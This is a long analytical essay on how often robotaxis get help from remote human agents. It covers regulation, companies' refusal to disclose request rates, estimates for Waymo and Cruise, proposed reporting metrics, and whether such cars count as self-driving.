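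UN Regulation 155 is law in many markets, but not in the United States. It requires carmakers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, as Hong explains. Its list of threats includes attacks on servers that communicate with vehicles and staff abusing their access. A carmaker must also manage risks from its suppliers and service providers, so the rules can indirectly affect a foreign vendor. But the duty falls on the manufacturer, so if a robotaxi company buys finished cars and runs its own operations centre, it is less clear who is responsible for the centre's security.

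The US connected-vehicle rule restricts car technology based on who makes it. It covers the equipment that connects a car to outside networks and the software that drives it, which China or Russia might exploit to steal data or manipulate cars. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles*, the ban on software with sufficient links to either country starts with model year 2027, and the ban on importing connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers and importers must declare that they comply. The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it excludes heavy trucks like Aurora's.

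The rule also bars manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from offering commercial driverless services in the United States, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025). That would presumably stop Baidu from running its own robotaxis there, wherever its remote staff were based.

The rule does not appear to cover Waymo's operations centres. It defines connectivity systems as items "installed in or on" a vehicle and covers only driving software that works "at the vehicle level", so a program on an agent's computer in Manila fits neither category. The Philippines is not one of the countries the rule targets, and a vendor there would not fall under it just for employing a Chinese citizen. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* reports that the bureau has confirmed this point about the nationality of employees and contractors.

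An earlier draft of the rule would have given the government a partial view of these centres by requiring companies to list the outside systems that a car's connectivity hardware connects to. The list might have included the servers that carry agents' advice. Manufacturers had complained about the burden of the declarations, and the Code of Federal Regulations does not now require that list.

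## How often robotaxis need human help

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles get remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changes what the vehicle was going to do. None gave a figure for either. Outsiders can only estimate from some old Cruise numbers and what Waymo has disclosed about its staff.

### Why the companies withhold the figure

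| Company | What it told Markey about frequency | Reason for giving no number |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Proprietary information, in general |
| May Mobility | It changes continually as the technology improves | No standard definition; confidential |
| Motional | Only how the mix of requests has changed | None |
| Nuro | Nothing specific | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
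| Tesla | Skipped the question | Trade secrets, in general |
| Waymo | Falling per mile; cars resolve most requests themselves | Trade secrets; the raw count is "not material" |
| Zoox | Nothing specific | None |

McNamara argues that competitors could use the numbers to learn how Waymo's engineering is progressing and how the company plans to grow. That is believable for Waymo's internal figures, which are sorted by city and time of day and could help a rival see where Waymo's software still performs poorly. Competitors would learn much less from a single national average published after a six-month delay.

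Nuro's security argument is weaker. An attacker would learn little from the number of requests per mile, though knowing how close an operations centre is to capacity might help someone overload it.

DuPuis reasonably objects that companies' numbers aren't comparable. One company may count a cabin check as a session while another may not, and a car that sends three questions about the same roadworks could log one session or three. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) doesn't settle the matter. It describes a remote assistant as someone who helps when the car "encounters a situation it cannot manage", so a strict reader could leave out the requests Waymo's cars send when they could confidently proceed. These differences are a reason to write a common definition, and the industry consortium that published the best practice on remote assistance could do it.

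McNamara also argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the system performs, because the cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of requests that agents answered, which Waymo also withheld. If agents answer so few requests, that number should reflect well on the company.

Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*, a blog post about the refusals, predicts that no company will disclose its rate unless they all do. The first company to publish would probably get unfavourable headlines, as Cruise did.

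### The figures from Cruise and Motional

Cruise's figures date from November 2023, shortly after it paused its service, so they don't show how often current cars need help. The New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to two people familiar with the operation (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023). Cruise then confirmed a figure of four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023).

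Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the Times had counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a human looked, Teslarati reported. He preferred to measure the share of time that cars received remote help, which he put at 2% to 4% in complex urban environments. He thought this was already low enough that reducing it further would save little money.

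The two measures are consistent, although "help every few miles" makes the car sound much less capable than "2% of the time" does. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a car takes 18 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is 22 to 43 seconds of help per session. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each car received help 2% to 4% of the time, an assistant would have been busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift, which is plausible. All of these numbers describe one company, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that Vogt and the Times were describing the same operation.

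Static obstacles fell from about 90% to 6% of Motional's remote interactions, but these percentages alone don't show whether interactions became more or less frequent overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that Motional's cars had 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022. The rate would since have fallen to about 11 if the 10 interactions that didn't involve static obstacles had stayed constant, or risen to 1,500 if the 90 that did had stayed constant. The first case is more likely, since Motional credits better software for the change.

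### An upper limit for Waymo

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can have received. By Waymo's figures for February 2026, the 70 agents on duty at any time supplied 11,760 hours of staff time a week. Spread over four million miles, that is 10.6 seconds per mile, or about 1.8 minutes per ride.

If each answer takes an agent *h* seconds, and agents spend a share *u* of their time answering, the average distance between answers is *h* / (10.6 × *u*) miles. With 30 seconds per answer and agents who are never idle, the cars could get at most one answer every 2.8 miles. Other assumptions give other limits:

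| Agent's time per answer | Miles between answers, agents always busy | Miles between answers, agents busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 120 seconds | 11.3 | 22.7 |

The weakest assumption is that each answer takes 30 seconds. Waymo's answers arrive in "a matter of seconds" on average, so 30 seconds may be too long, and a shorter time would allow more answers.

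Most of the other corrections lower the number of answers. If agents were never idle, requests would queue and answers couldn't arrive in seconds. Staff also spend some time on crashes and cabin checks. If ten of the 70 agents handled crashes, the other 60 were busy half the time, and every ride ended with a ten-second cabin check, those 60 would have time for one 30-second answer about every 8.5 miles, or slightly more than one per ride. These assumptions are guesses, but they show how sensitive the limit is to such changes.

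The true rate could be far lower still, because Waymo's data sets no minimum and the seventy people might spend most of their shifts waiting.

The calculation also limits only how often agents answer requests, not how often cars send them. If cars resolved nine in ten requests before an agent opened them, one answer every 8.5 miles would mean one request every 0.85 miles. So Waymo's cars could be sending requests more often than Cruise's did in 2023 while getting answers less often.

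Comparing the two companies by time also doesn't prove that Waymo's cars needed less help than Cruise's had. At 15 mph, 10.6 seconds per mile is 159 seconds per hour of driving, so Waymo had enough staff to help each moving car up to 4.4% of the time. Cruise's cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. McNamara says software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but he gives no baseline or percentage.

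All of this describes one month. Waymo has since expanded, and The Star reported in August that its cars kept encountering new situations for which they had no set response. A national average could hide an increase in how often cars need help in new cities if the rate is falling in cities Waymo already served.

### Whether companies should have to publish it

Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that companies advertise their cars as autonomous and safer than people, so the public should know how much human guidance the cars rely on. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's operators can drive the cars and the company sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant supervision.

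Tesla's remote takeovers are also the easiest kind of help to measure. The car's system has to grant control, so each takeover has a clear beginning and end, which avoids the problem of defining a "request". Tesla could publish the number of takeovers and the distance its operators drove without revealing how its software works.

Disclosure also matters for practical reasons. A regulator can't judge whether an operations centre has enough staff without knowing how many requests it receives. Researchers need the number too. Daw and colleagues didn't have it, so they used California's disengagement reports.

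The Reason Foundation, though an opponent of strict rules, has treated request rates as useful. An early version of SB 1246, California's new law on driverless cars, would have required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. The foundation criticised that ratio partly because it ignored measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. It did not argue for publishing those figures, but a regulator could hardly base staffing rules on them without collecting them.

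A published request rate could still do harm by penalising caution. A car that requests help before crossing a junction with dead traffic signals would look worse than one that drives straight across. Companies could also lower the rate without improving anything, by making their software send a request only when its confidence is very low, or by combining several questions into one. When Waymo reduced how often its cars request help at dead signals, its rate presumably fell, but the rate alone would not show whether the checks it cut had been unnecessary or had been preventing mistakes.

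The rate of help requests is also a poor guide to crash risk, partly because a car that confidently misreads a scene doesn't ask for help. In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, a Brad Ideas post about the 2023 figures, Templeton argues that requests a few times an hour are not about safety and don't make the business unviable. Waymo's record supports him on safety. Its cars could call on agents throughout 127 million driverless miles, and McNamara reports that they had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas.

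For years, California required companies to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped these reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". A bare count of remote requests would probably have the same flaw. Companies should still publish some data, because most of the objections are to publishing the request rate by itself.

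### Measures that are harder to misread

In the second half of his question, Markey asked for the number of answers that change a car's behaviour, which is the better measure because it excludes cabin checks and requests that resolve themselves. To count these answers consistently, the car would have to record what it planned to do just before each answer arrived. An answer would count if the car was waiting and then drove on because an agent replied. The "No" in Austin would count, even though it was only a reply to a factual question. Companies already log their agents' inputs, so the main extra work would be storing the car's plan beside each one.

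Measuring the error rate requires independent reviewers and a random sample of sessions, because reviewing only the sessions followed by trouble would miss wrong answers that did no harm. If about 1% of answers are wrong, reviewing 10,000 would usually give the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers should also sample difficult scenes in which the car didn't send a request, because otherwise a company could improve its score by having its cars guess instead of asking for help.

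Response times should be reported as percentiles. If 99 cars get an answer in five seconds and one waits ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds, which matches neither the usual wait nor the long one. The median would show the typical wait, and the slowest 1% would show the failures. The data should include requests that ended without an answer, because a car may wait four minutes before finding its own way out.

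The last measure is the number of stranded cars, along with how long each was stuck, what it blocked and what got it moving. This measure matters most to other people on the road.

Two invented companies show how these measures can contradict a raw count:

| Per 10,000 miles, unless stated | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 500 |
| Answers that changed the car's behaviour | 150 | 300 |
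| Share of answers that were wrong | 0.5% | 2% |
| Wait exceeded by the slowest 1% of requests | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Cars stranded | 1 | 5 |

Company B's cars rely on human answers twice as often as Company A's, and the answers they get are worse. But they send only a quarter as many requests, so a headline based on request counts would make them seem more independent.

Publishing the measures together also makes them harder to manipulate. If a company reduces requests for help by leaving cars where they are, the number of stranded cars will rise. If it pushes agents to answer faster, the error rate will probably rise.

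The figures should also separate city streets from freeways. A vehicle that needs an answer twice an hour needs one every 7.5 miles at 15 mph and every 30 miles at 60 mph. Aurora's trucks could therefore look four times as independent as robotaxis just because they drive faster.

### What regulators collect now

NHTSA's reporting system focuses on crashes, so most remote requests don't appear in it. Zoox also operated under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and requires reporting. Nalevanko doesn't say whether those reports include request rates, but the exemption shows that NHTSA can set conditions on remote staff when it grants permission.

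The California DMV is one of two agencies that collect data in the state. Under its April 2026 rules, it receives reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. The system-failure reports apply only when a test driver takes over, so they don't fill the gap left by disengagement reports. The immobilisation reports cover driverless cars, but the department's explanation of "manual intervention" mentions a person driving the car, or a remote driver supporting a car without controls. It doesn't mention advice, so a car that an agent frees by suggesting a path may never appear in the data.

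Before 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission collected details of trips, collisions, citations and complaints, but not of cars that, in its words, "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* added these stoppages to the required data. Companies must also report collisions to the commission and NHTSA within a day, according to Transportation Today's *California updates reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles*.

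After the December 2025 power cut, San Francisco told the commission that its own records couldn't give a full picture of how robotaxis had affected the emergency response. The city relied partly on the stoppages that Waymo had reported, but that data couldn't show how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an agent.

The commission's next rules may not change this. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision published in September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Data on remote assistance is not among its five topics.

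SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028, goes further. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists the data that companies must send the DMV every quarter, including immobilisations, obstructions, crashes and how quickly technicians reach a car. The DMV must publish summaries. Companies must also report requests from emergency officials, but the list doesn't include requests from the cars. The omission is odd because the same law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and the DMV will have trouble checking whether a company has enough without session counts.

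Markey's AV Safety Data Act would be a good place to add a count of the remote assistants' answers that changed a car's behaviour. Companies would already have to report their mileage under the bill, so the rate per mile could be calculated.

Legislators who want data on stranded cars could copy drafts of a 2024 California bill on LegiScan, a site that tracks legislation. The drafts would have required a record of how many seconds each car was stuck and whether it blocked a bus lane, a junction or an emergency vehicle. One version would also have required a record of whether the car's own system, a remote operator or a tow truck cleared it. That would let the public see how often remote staff clear a car without anyone going to it, and how often someone still has to go.

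## Do robotaxis drive themselves?

People use "self-driving" to mean several different things, so complete figures on remote help would not settle whether robotaxis drive themselves. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, defines robotaxis as vehicles "without human drivers". Koopman (2025) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that no current service fits that description.

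### Four meanings of "self-driving"

| Claim | What would make it false | Waymo's service |
|---|---|---|
| The system does the moment-to-moment driving | A person steers, brakes or watches the road for the car | True nearly all the time; disputed when an agent identifies something for the car |
| The car stays safe without help | It becomes dangerous if nobody answers | Waymo designed its cars to pull over, but some have stopped in traffic |
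| The car finishes its trips without help | Some trips continue only because a person answered | False for some trips; Waymo does not publish the share |
| The service needs little human labour | It takes a large staff to keep the cars running | False; Waymo also relies on mechanics, electricians, depot staff and guards |

Suppose a robotaxi heading to the airport drives perfectly until it meets a confusing set of cones, then parks at the kerb and waits for help. If nobody answered, no one would be hurt, but the passenger would miss their flight. A fleet of such cars drives itself and stays safe alone, but it needs people on duty to finish some trips, as well as cleaners and mechanics. AVSC's industry best practice describes much the same sequence, in which a car that meets something beyond its design goes to a minimal risk condition and can request help.

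SAE's *J3016* (2021) recommends avoiding the word "self-driving". People use it to mean that no driver is present, that no user is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task, which would make a car with adaptive cruise control self-driving.

SAE also rejects the term "autonomous", on the grounds that a system that depends on outsiders for important functions should be called "cooperative" instead. McNamara calls the Waymo Driver "fully autonomous" in the same letter in which he cites SAE's J3016 standard to show that Waymo's remote agents only assist. Under that standard, a car that sometimes needs an agent to finish a trip is arguably cooperative. SAE doesn't specify how important the function has to be, so Waymo could reply that occasional advice isn't important enough.

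### The argument that they do not

The sceptical case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Robotaxis need human judgement in hard cases.
2. Whoever supplies the judgement that decides what a car does is doing part of the driving.
3. So robotaxis do not fully drive themselves.

Companies dispute that their cars need human judgement. Steakley writes that Tesla designed its system to drive safely "without the need for remote assistance". But Tesla also employs people to get cars moving again. Both statements can be true if the cars can stay safe on their own but need help to finish some trips.

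The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that if staff often help the cars, then the cars rely heavily on people, which undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. No company disclosed how often its staff help, so the argument is conditional, and a very low rate would defeat it.

The office also points out that several companies' cars pull over if they can't reach their staff in time. These cars can't finish the trip without staff, but they can reach a safe stop on their own, so the office goes too far when it takes this as a sign that they rely on timely human information in dangerous or uncertain situations.

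Koopman argues that anyone whose input directly brings about a crash is in some sense a driver. That would include a remote agent who causes a crash by wrongly telling the car that a light is green, however rarely agents are asked for such input. At the Senate hearing, Waymo described an agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input, because in modern cars a computer weighs it against others before setting how much power reaches the wheels.

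Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, supports this with an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed track and only has to stop and go at traffic lights. At first a person on board works the pedals. Koopman then changes one thing at a time:

- The person moves to a remote centre and gets a video feed.
- Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
- Software takes over the stopping and going, while the person watches for mistakes.
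- The software starts asking the person about lights it is unsure of.
- The person stops watching and connects only when the software asks.
- The company changes the job title from "operator" to "assistant".

The last change alters nothing about how the shuttle works, so Koopman asks where the person stopped driving. He finds no obvious place.

A series of small changes doesn't prove that the two ends are alike, though. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. A reasonable place to draw the line is where the person stops watching and the software has to notice everything else. The British definition from BSI supports the same line, unless pressing "go" counts as accelerating.

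The shuttle is also simpler than a robotaxi, which helps Koopman's argument. Traffic lights are its only driving task, so the person who answers the question about the light does all the driving at that moment. A robotaxi agent settles one fact while the system keeps track of lanes, cyclists and speed. The agent is therefore responsible for part of the driving without being *the* driver, and partial responsibility is enough for the sceptical argument.

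The premise about judgement is therefore more accurate for factual answers, such as the colour of a light, than for suggested paths, which the car can change or reject.

It is harder to accept Koopman's suggestion that Waymo's cars may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while they ask for help. He is right that SAE allows a car to change level during a trip. But at Level 2 a human driver has to supervise the system and respond to whatever it misses. An agent reading a question about a traffic light has no brake pedal and isn't watching for pedestrians. If the car were at Level 2, nobody would be supervising it, which would be more alarming than having a remote driver.

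Koopman later moved away from the question of who is driving. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* separates six jobs: operating a vehicle, supervising it, making decisions it requests, responding to incidents, standing by, and doing maintenance. An agent who answers a question about a school bus is a decision-maker, with a duty to take care over that answer but no duty to watch the car. That term describes the agent's work better than "driver" or "assistant".

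He also poses a dilemma for companies that call the advice harmless: either a different answer would have changed what the car did, so the person had a role in safety, or no answer could have changed anything, so the request was pointless. Waymo could object that its cars sometimes request advice when they could confidently proceed, but the dilemma still applies, because a second opinion is useful only if a "no" would sometimes stop the car.

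### What the definitions can settle

The companies mainly reply that the system, by definition, does all the driving. Owens calls Nuro's system "the only driver and operator" of a driverless vehicle, which matches SAE's description of Level 4.

However, SAE explains that a level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. No set of tests can conclusively verify a level, and a system that performs badly doesn't automatically lose it. So a Waymo car could remain Level 4 even when a remote agent misidentified a school bus for it. This answers Koopman's point about Level 2, but it makes the label poor evidence of whether the software or a person made a particular decision on the road.

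One of SAE's examples supports the sceptics. SAE classifies a system as Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it relies, even occasionally, on a remote person to perform the fallback, the response that gets the car to safety. SAE adds that this would not in itself make the system unsafe.

A US federal judge has gone further in the sceptics' direction. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), investors accused General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise of exaggerating what Cruise's cars could do. Judge Shalina Kumar wrote that a car is not Level 4 if a remote operator performs any part of the driving task within the conditions the car was built for. Her examples included perceiving road conditions and deciding how to manoeuvre. By that reading, telling a car whether a bus has its signals on would count as part of the driving task.

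The ruling is weaker support than it looks because the defendants had not disputed this reading of the standard. The judge also had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, including the claim that staff manually directed Cruise's cars 2% to 4% of the time.

Experts drafting UN rules have struggled with the same boundary. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal covering cars that need support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task. But SAE counts tactical functions as part of the driving task. The two descriptions are compatible only if supporting a function is different from performing it, and Koopman and the companies disagree about whether it is. The proposal would replace a passage explaining that the experts had not agreed on definitions.

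### Controllers, police officers and dispatchers

Defenders of the companies can point to air traffic controllers, who tell pilots when to land and which way to turn but don't fly the aircraft. Someone can therefore have a lot of influence over a journey without being the driver.

Even if remote agents are like air traffic controllers, their influence may still be harmful. A controller's mistake can cause a collision, which is why controllers need official qualifications. A pilot can also question an instruction that makes no sense, but the Austin car had no good way to query the "No" it received. If agents are like controllers, that is a reason to regulate them as safety staff.

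A robotaxi that requests help with traffic cones is more like a driver who asks a police officer how to get past a closed road. The driver is still driving after the officer waves them through. But unlike a remote assistant, the officer is standing in the street and has legal authority over traffic. The driver can also see the same scene as the officer and remains answerable for hitting someone.

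The comparison changes if the driver has poor eyesight and asks a passenger whether the light is red. Most people would say that this person is driving, because they are still steering and braking, but that they shouldn't be driving alone. The companies' replies mostly address who is driving rather than whether the driver can manage without help.

The industry disagrees about whether remote assistants are like dispatchers. Interiano's comparison to trucking dispatchers fits only the simpler requests. A trucking dispatcher can warn a driver about a closed road, but nobody expects a dispatcher to identify an object in front of the truck.

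Waymo objects to the analogy because aircraft dispatchers, unlike its agents, follow a whole flight. An agent therefore knows less about the journey when answering, but that doesn't make the answer less important. American airline dispatchers also hold federal certificates and share responsibility with the captain for planning and delaying flights, so accepting the analogy would encourage similar rules for agents.

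### Two imaginary cars

Imagine two driverless cars. The first requests help every mile but parks safely if nobody replies. At the average distance Waymo's cars were covering in February 2026, it would send about 69,000 requests a year. The second requests help only once a year, but it will crash if the right answer doesn't arrive in time.

Suppose one robotaxi requests help constantly but could lose all contact with staff without endangering anyone, while another requests help only once a year, when it would otherwise crash. The first would look very dependent in a published request rate, and it would be a poor taxi when the operations centre was busy. The second would look almost perfectly independent, but in a fleet of 3,000 such cars, staff would face about eight of these emergencies a day. If they failed in 1% of them, the fleet would have 30 crashes a year.

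A robotaxi should run without a driver only if it can always stop safely on its own, though it may still need help to finish most trips. Safety depends on what the car does when a request for help goes unanswered, while the number of requests mainly affects cost and delay.

A third kind of car is safe without human help but acts on wrong answers from remote assistants. The car in Austin behaved this way. A company can therefore truthfully promise that its cars are safe without human help while running a service in which that help makes them less safe.

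If a program in a data centre replaced the agents and gave the same answers, including the wrong ones, the car would depend on outside help as much as before, and that help would be no more accurate. The service would need fewer people, though, and many passengers would call it fully self-driving. Koopman expects cost pressure to push companies towards using chatbots for this work. If they do, the safety problem will remain, even though critics will no longer be able to object that humans secretly help the cars.

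### The people behind the service

Critics of automation have long argued that it hides work instead of removing it. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019) describes the people who label data and check content for services that customers assume are automated. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point about factories and control rooms in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Remote assistance fits her description well, since agents get the scenes that the software has trouble interpreting.

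The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) mentions the fear that a driverless company with people in its vehicles might seem to be "Wizard of Oz-ing this thing". The suspicion that people are secretly doing a machine's work is reasonable in general. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) describes a case in which investors alleged that GigaCloud advertised complex AI software but relied on manual calculations and 100 IT employees. A court let that claim proceed.

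Waymo's remote agents could have helped each moving car for at most about 4% of its driving time, so software must have been doing nearly all the driving. The company had also disclosed its remote help. The accusation of trickery is therefore wrong, at least about the driving.

The complaint about neglected workers is stronger. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) introduces an interview with a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots and contrasts the work with billboards that welcome people to the future. Koopman also mentions gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Taxi drivers used to clean the car and close its doors themselves, and they also dealt with lost passengers and the police. Robotaxi companies have automated the driving and divided much of the driver's other work among agents, cleaners and roadside crews.

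Any taxi service would need some of this labour, so that part isn't evidence that the cars don't drive themselves, though it counts against claims that the service runs without workers. In the General Motors case, investors alleged that Cruise had 1.5 workers supporting each vehicle. An ordinary taxi has only one driver at a time, but it needs several if it is on the road all day.

### Whether "fully autonomous" misleads people

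Waymo's *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) announced that the company would stop using the term "self-driving". Some carmakers were using it for driver-assistance systems, and Waymo feared that their customers would take their hands off the wheel. It argued that misusing the term could lead to deaths. CDLLife's *Waymo drops term "self-driving" from autonomous driving technology* quotes a company statement that "Waymo's vehicles don't drive themselves". Waymo meant that it was automating the task of driving, not that people drive the cars.

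The new wording distinguishes Waymo's technology from systems that need a driver's attention, but it gives no information about remote staff. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, declined to follow Waymo, saying the industry shouldn't rename its technology because of other companies' misleading marketing.

Whether "fully autonomous" misleads passengers depends on what they use the phrase to decide. Passengers will never have to take over the driving, so the phrase is accurate for someone who wants to sleep on the way home. It is less helpful to someone who would mind a remote worker checking the cabin, or who assumes that no human mistake can affect the trip.

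The best legal evidence concerns investors instead of passengers. In the General Motors ruling, Judge Kumar treated three similar-sounding claims differently:

| What the companies said | How the judge expected investors to read it | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless", "fully autonomous" | No safety driver in the car, though people might help remotely | Claim dismissed |
| "The human out of the loop" | Possibly no human input at all | Plausibly false |
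| "Level 4" | The car meets SAE's technical requirements | Plausibly false; claims against Cruise and two of its executives survived |

The context decided the first of these, because General Motors had repeatedly explained that "fully driverless" meant no driver in the vehicle, and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. A company that used the same words without such explanations might not fare as well. Passengers who see only a billboard have much less context than investors who read safety reports and listen to earnings calls.

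The judge was deciding only which claims could go forward, so none of these results establishes that anyone lied. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that she released General Motors and its executives from the case in February 2026. She did so because others had made the remaining statements, so the decision doesn't settle whether those statements were true.

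Britain's Automated Vehicles Act addresses marketing more directly by letting the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles. This would mainly protect people who buy cars with driver assistance. Companies could presumably still use the terms for an authorised robotaxi whose remote agents only answer the vehicle's requests for help, even if it sent a request on every trip.

A more informative advertisement would say that nobody drives the car, either from the front seat or remotely, but that staff can give it guidance when its software has low confidence. Waymo could truthfully say this, but Tesla would have to add that its staff can drive the car remotely in rare cases.

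### What a safety record measures

Companies often cite their crash figures when people doubt that their cars drive themselves. Waymo's figures are impressive, but its cars had remote agents available throughout, so they measure the cars and the staff together. The figures alone don't show whether the agents prevented some crashes, caused a few, or made no difference.

For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, the right safety figure is the one for the car and its remote staff combined. Koopman also thinks what matters is whether the two are acceptably safe together. He and Waymo disagree about what to call the remote agents, but a good combined record is consistent with both positions.

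Most of the credit probably belongs to the cars. Avoiding a collision often takes less than a second, and Waymo's agents need several seconds to answer, so they can't have made the emergency stops. The figures are therefore good evidence that the system does the moment-to-moment driving well, but much weaker evidence that it would handle a dark traffic signal or a school bus correctly without an agent's help.

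Waymo could separate the agents' effect on safety from the driving software's by replaying recorded requests in simulation, once with the agent's answer and once without it. If 10,000 replayed requests led to 30 collisions with the answers and 10 without them, the agents would be making the cars more dangerous, even if the service remained much safer than human drivers. Waymo would also have to count the simulated cars that stayed stuck, because a car blocking an ambulance doesn't appear in a crash record.
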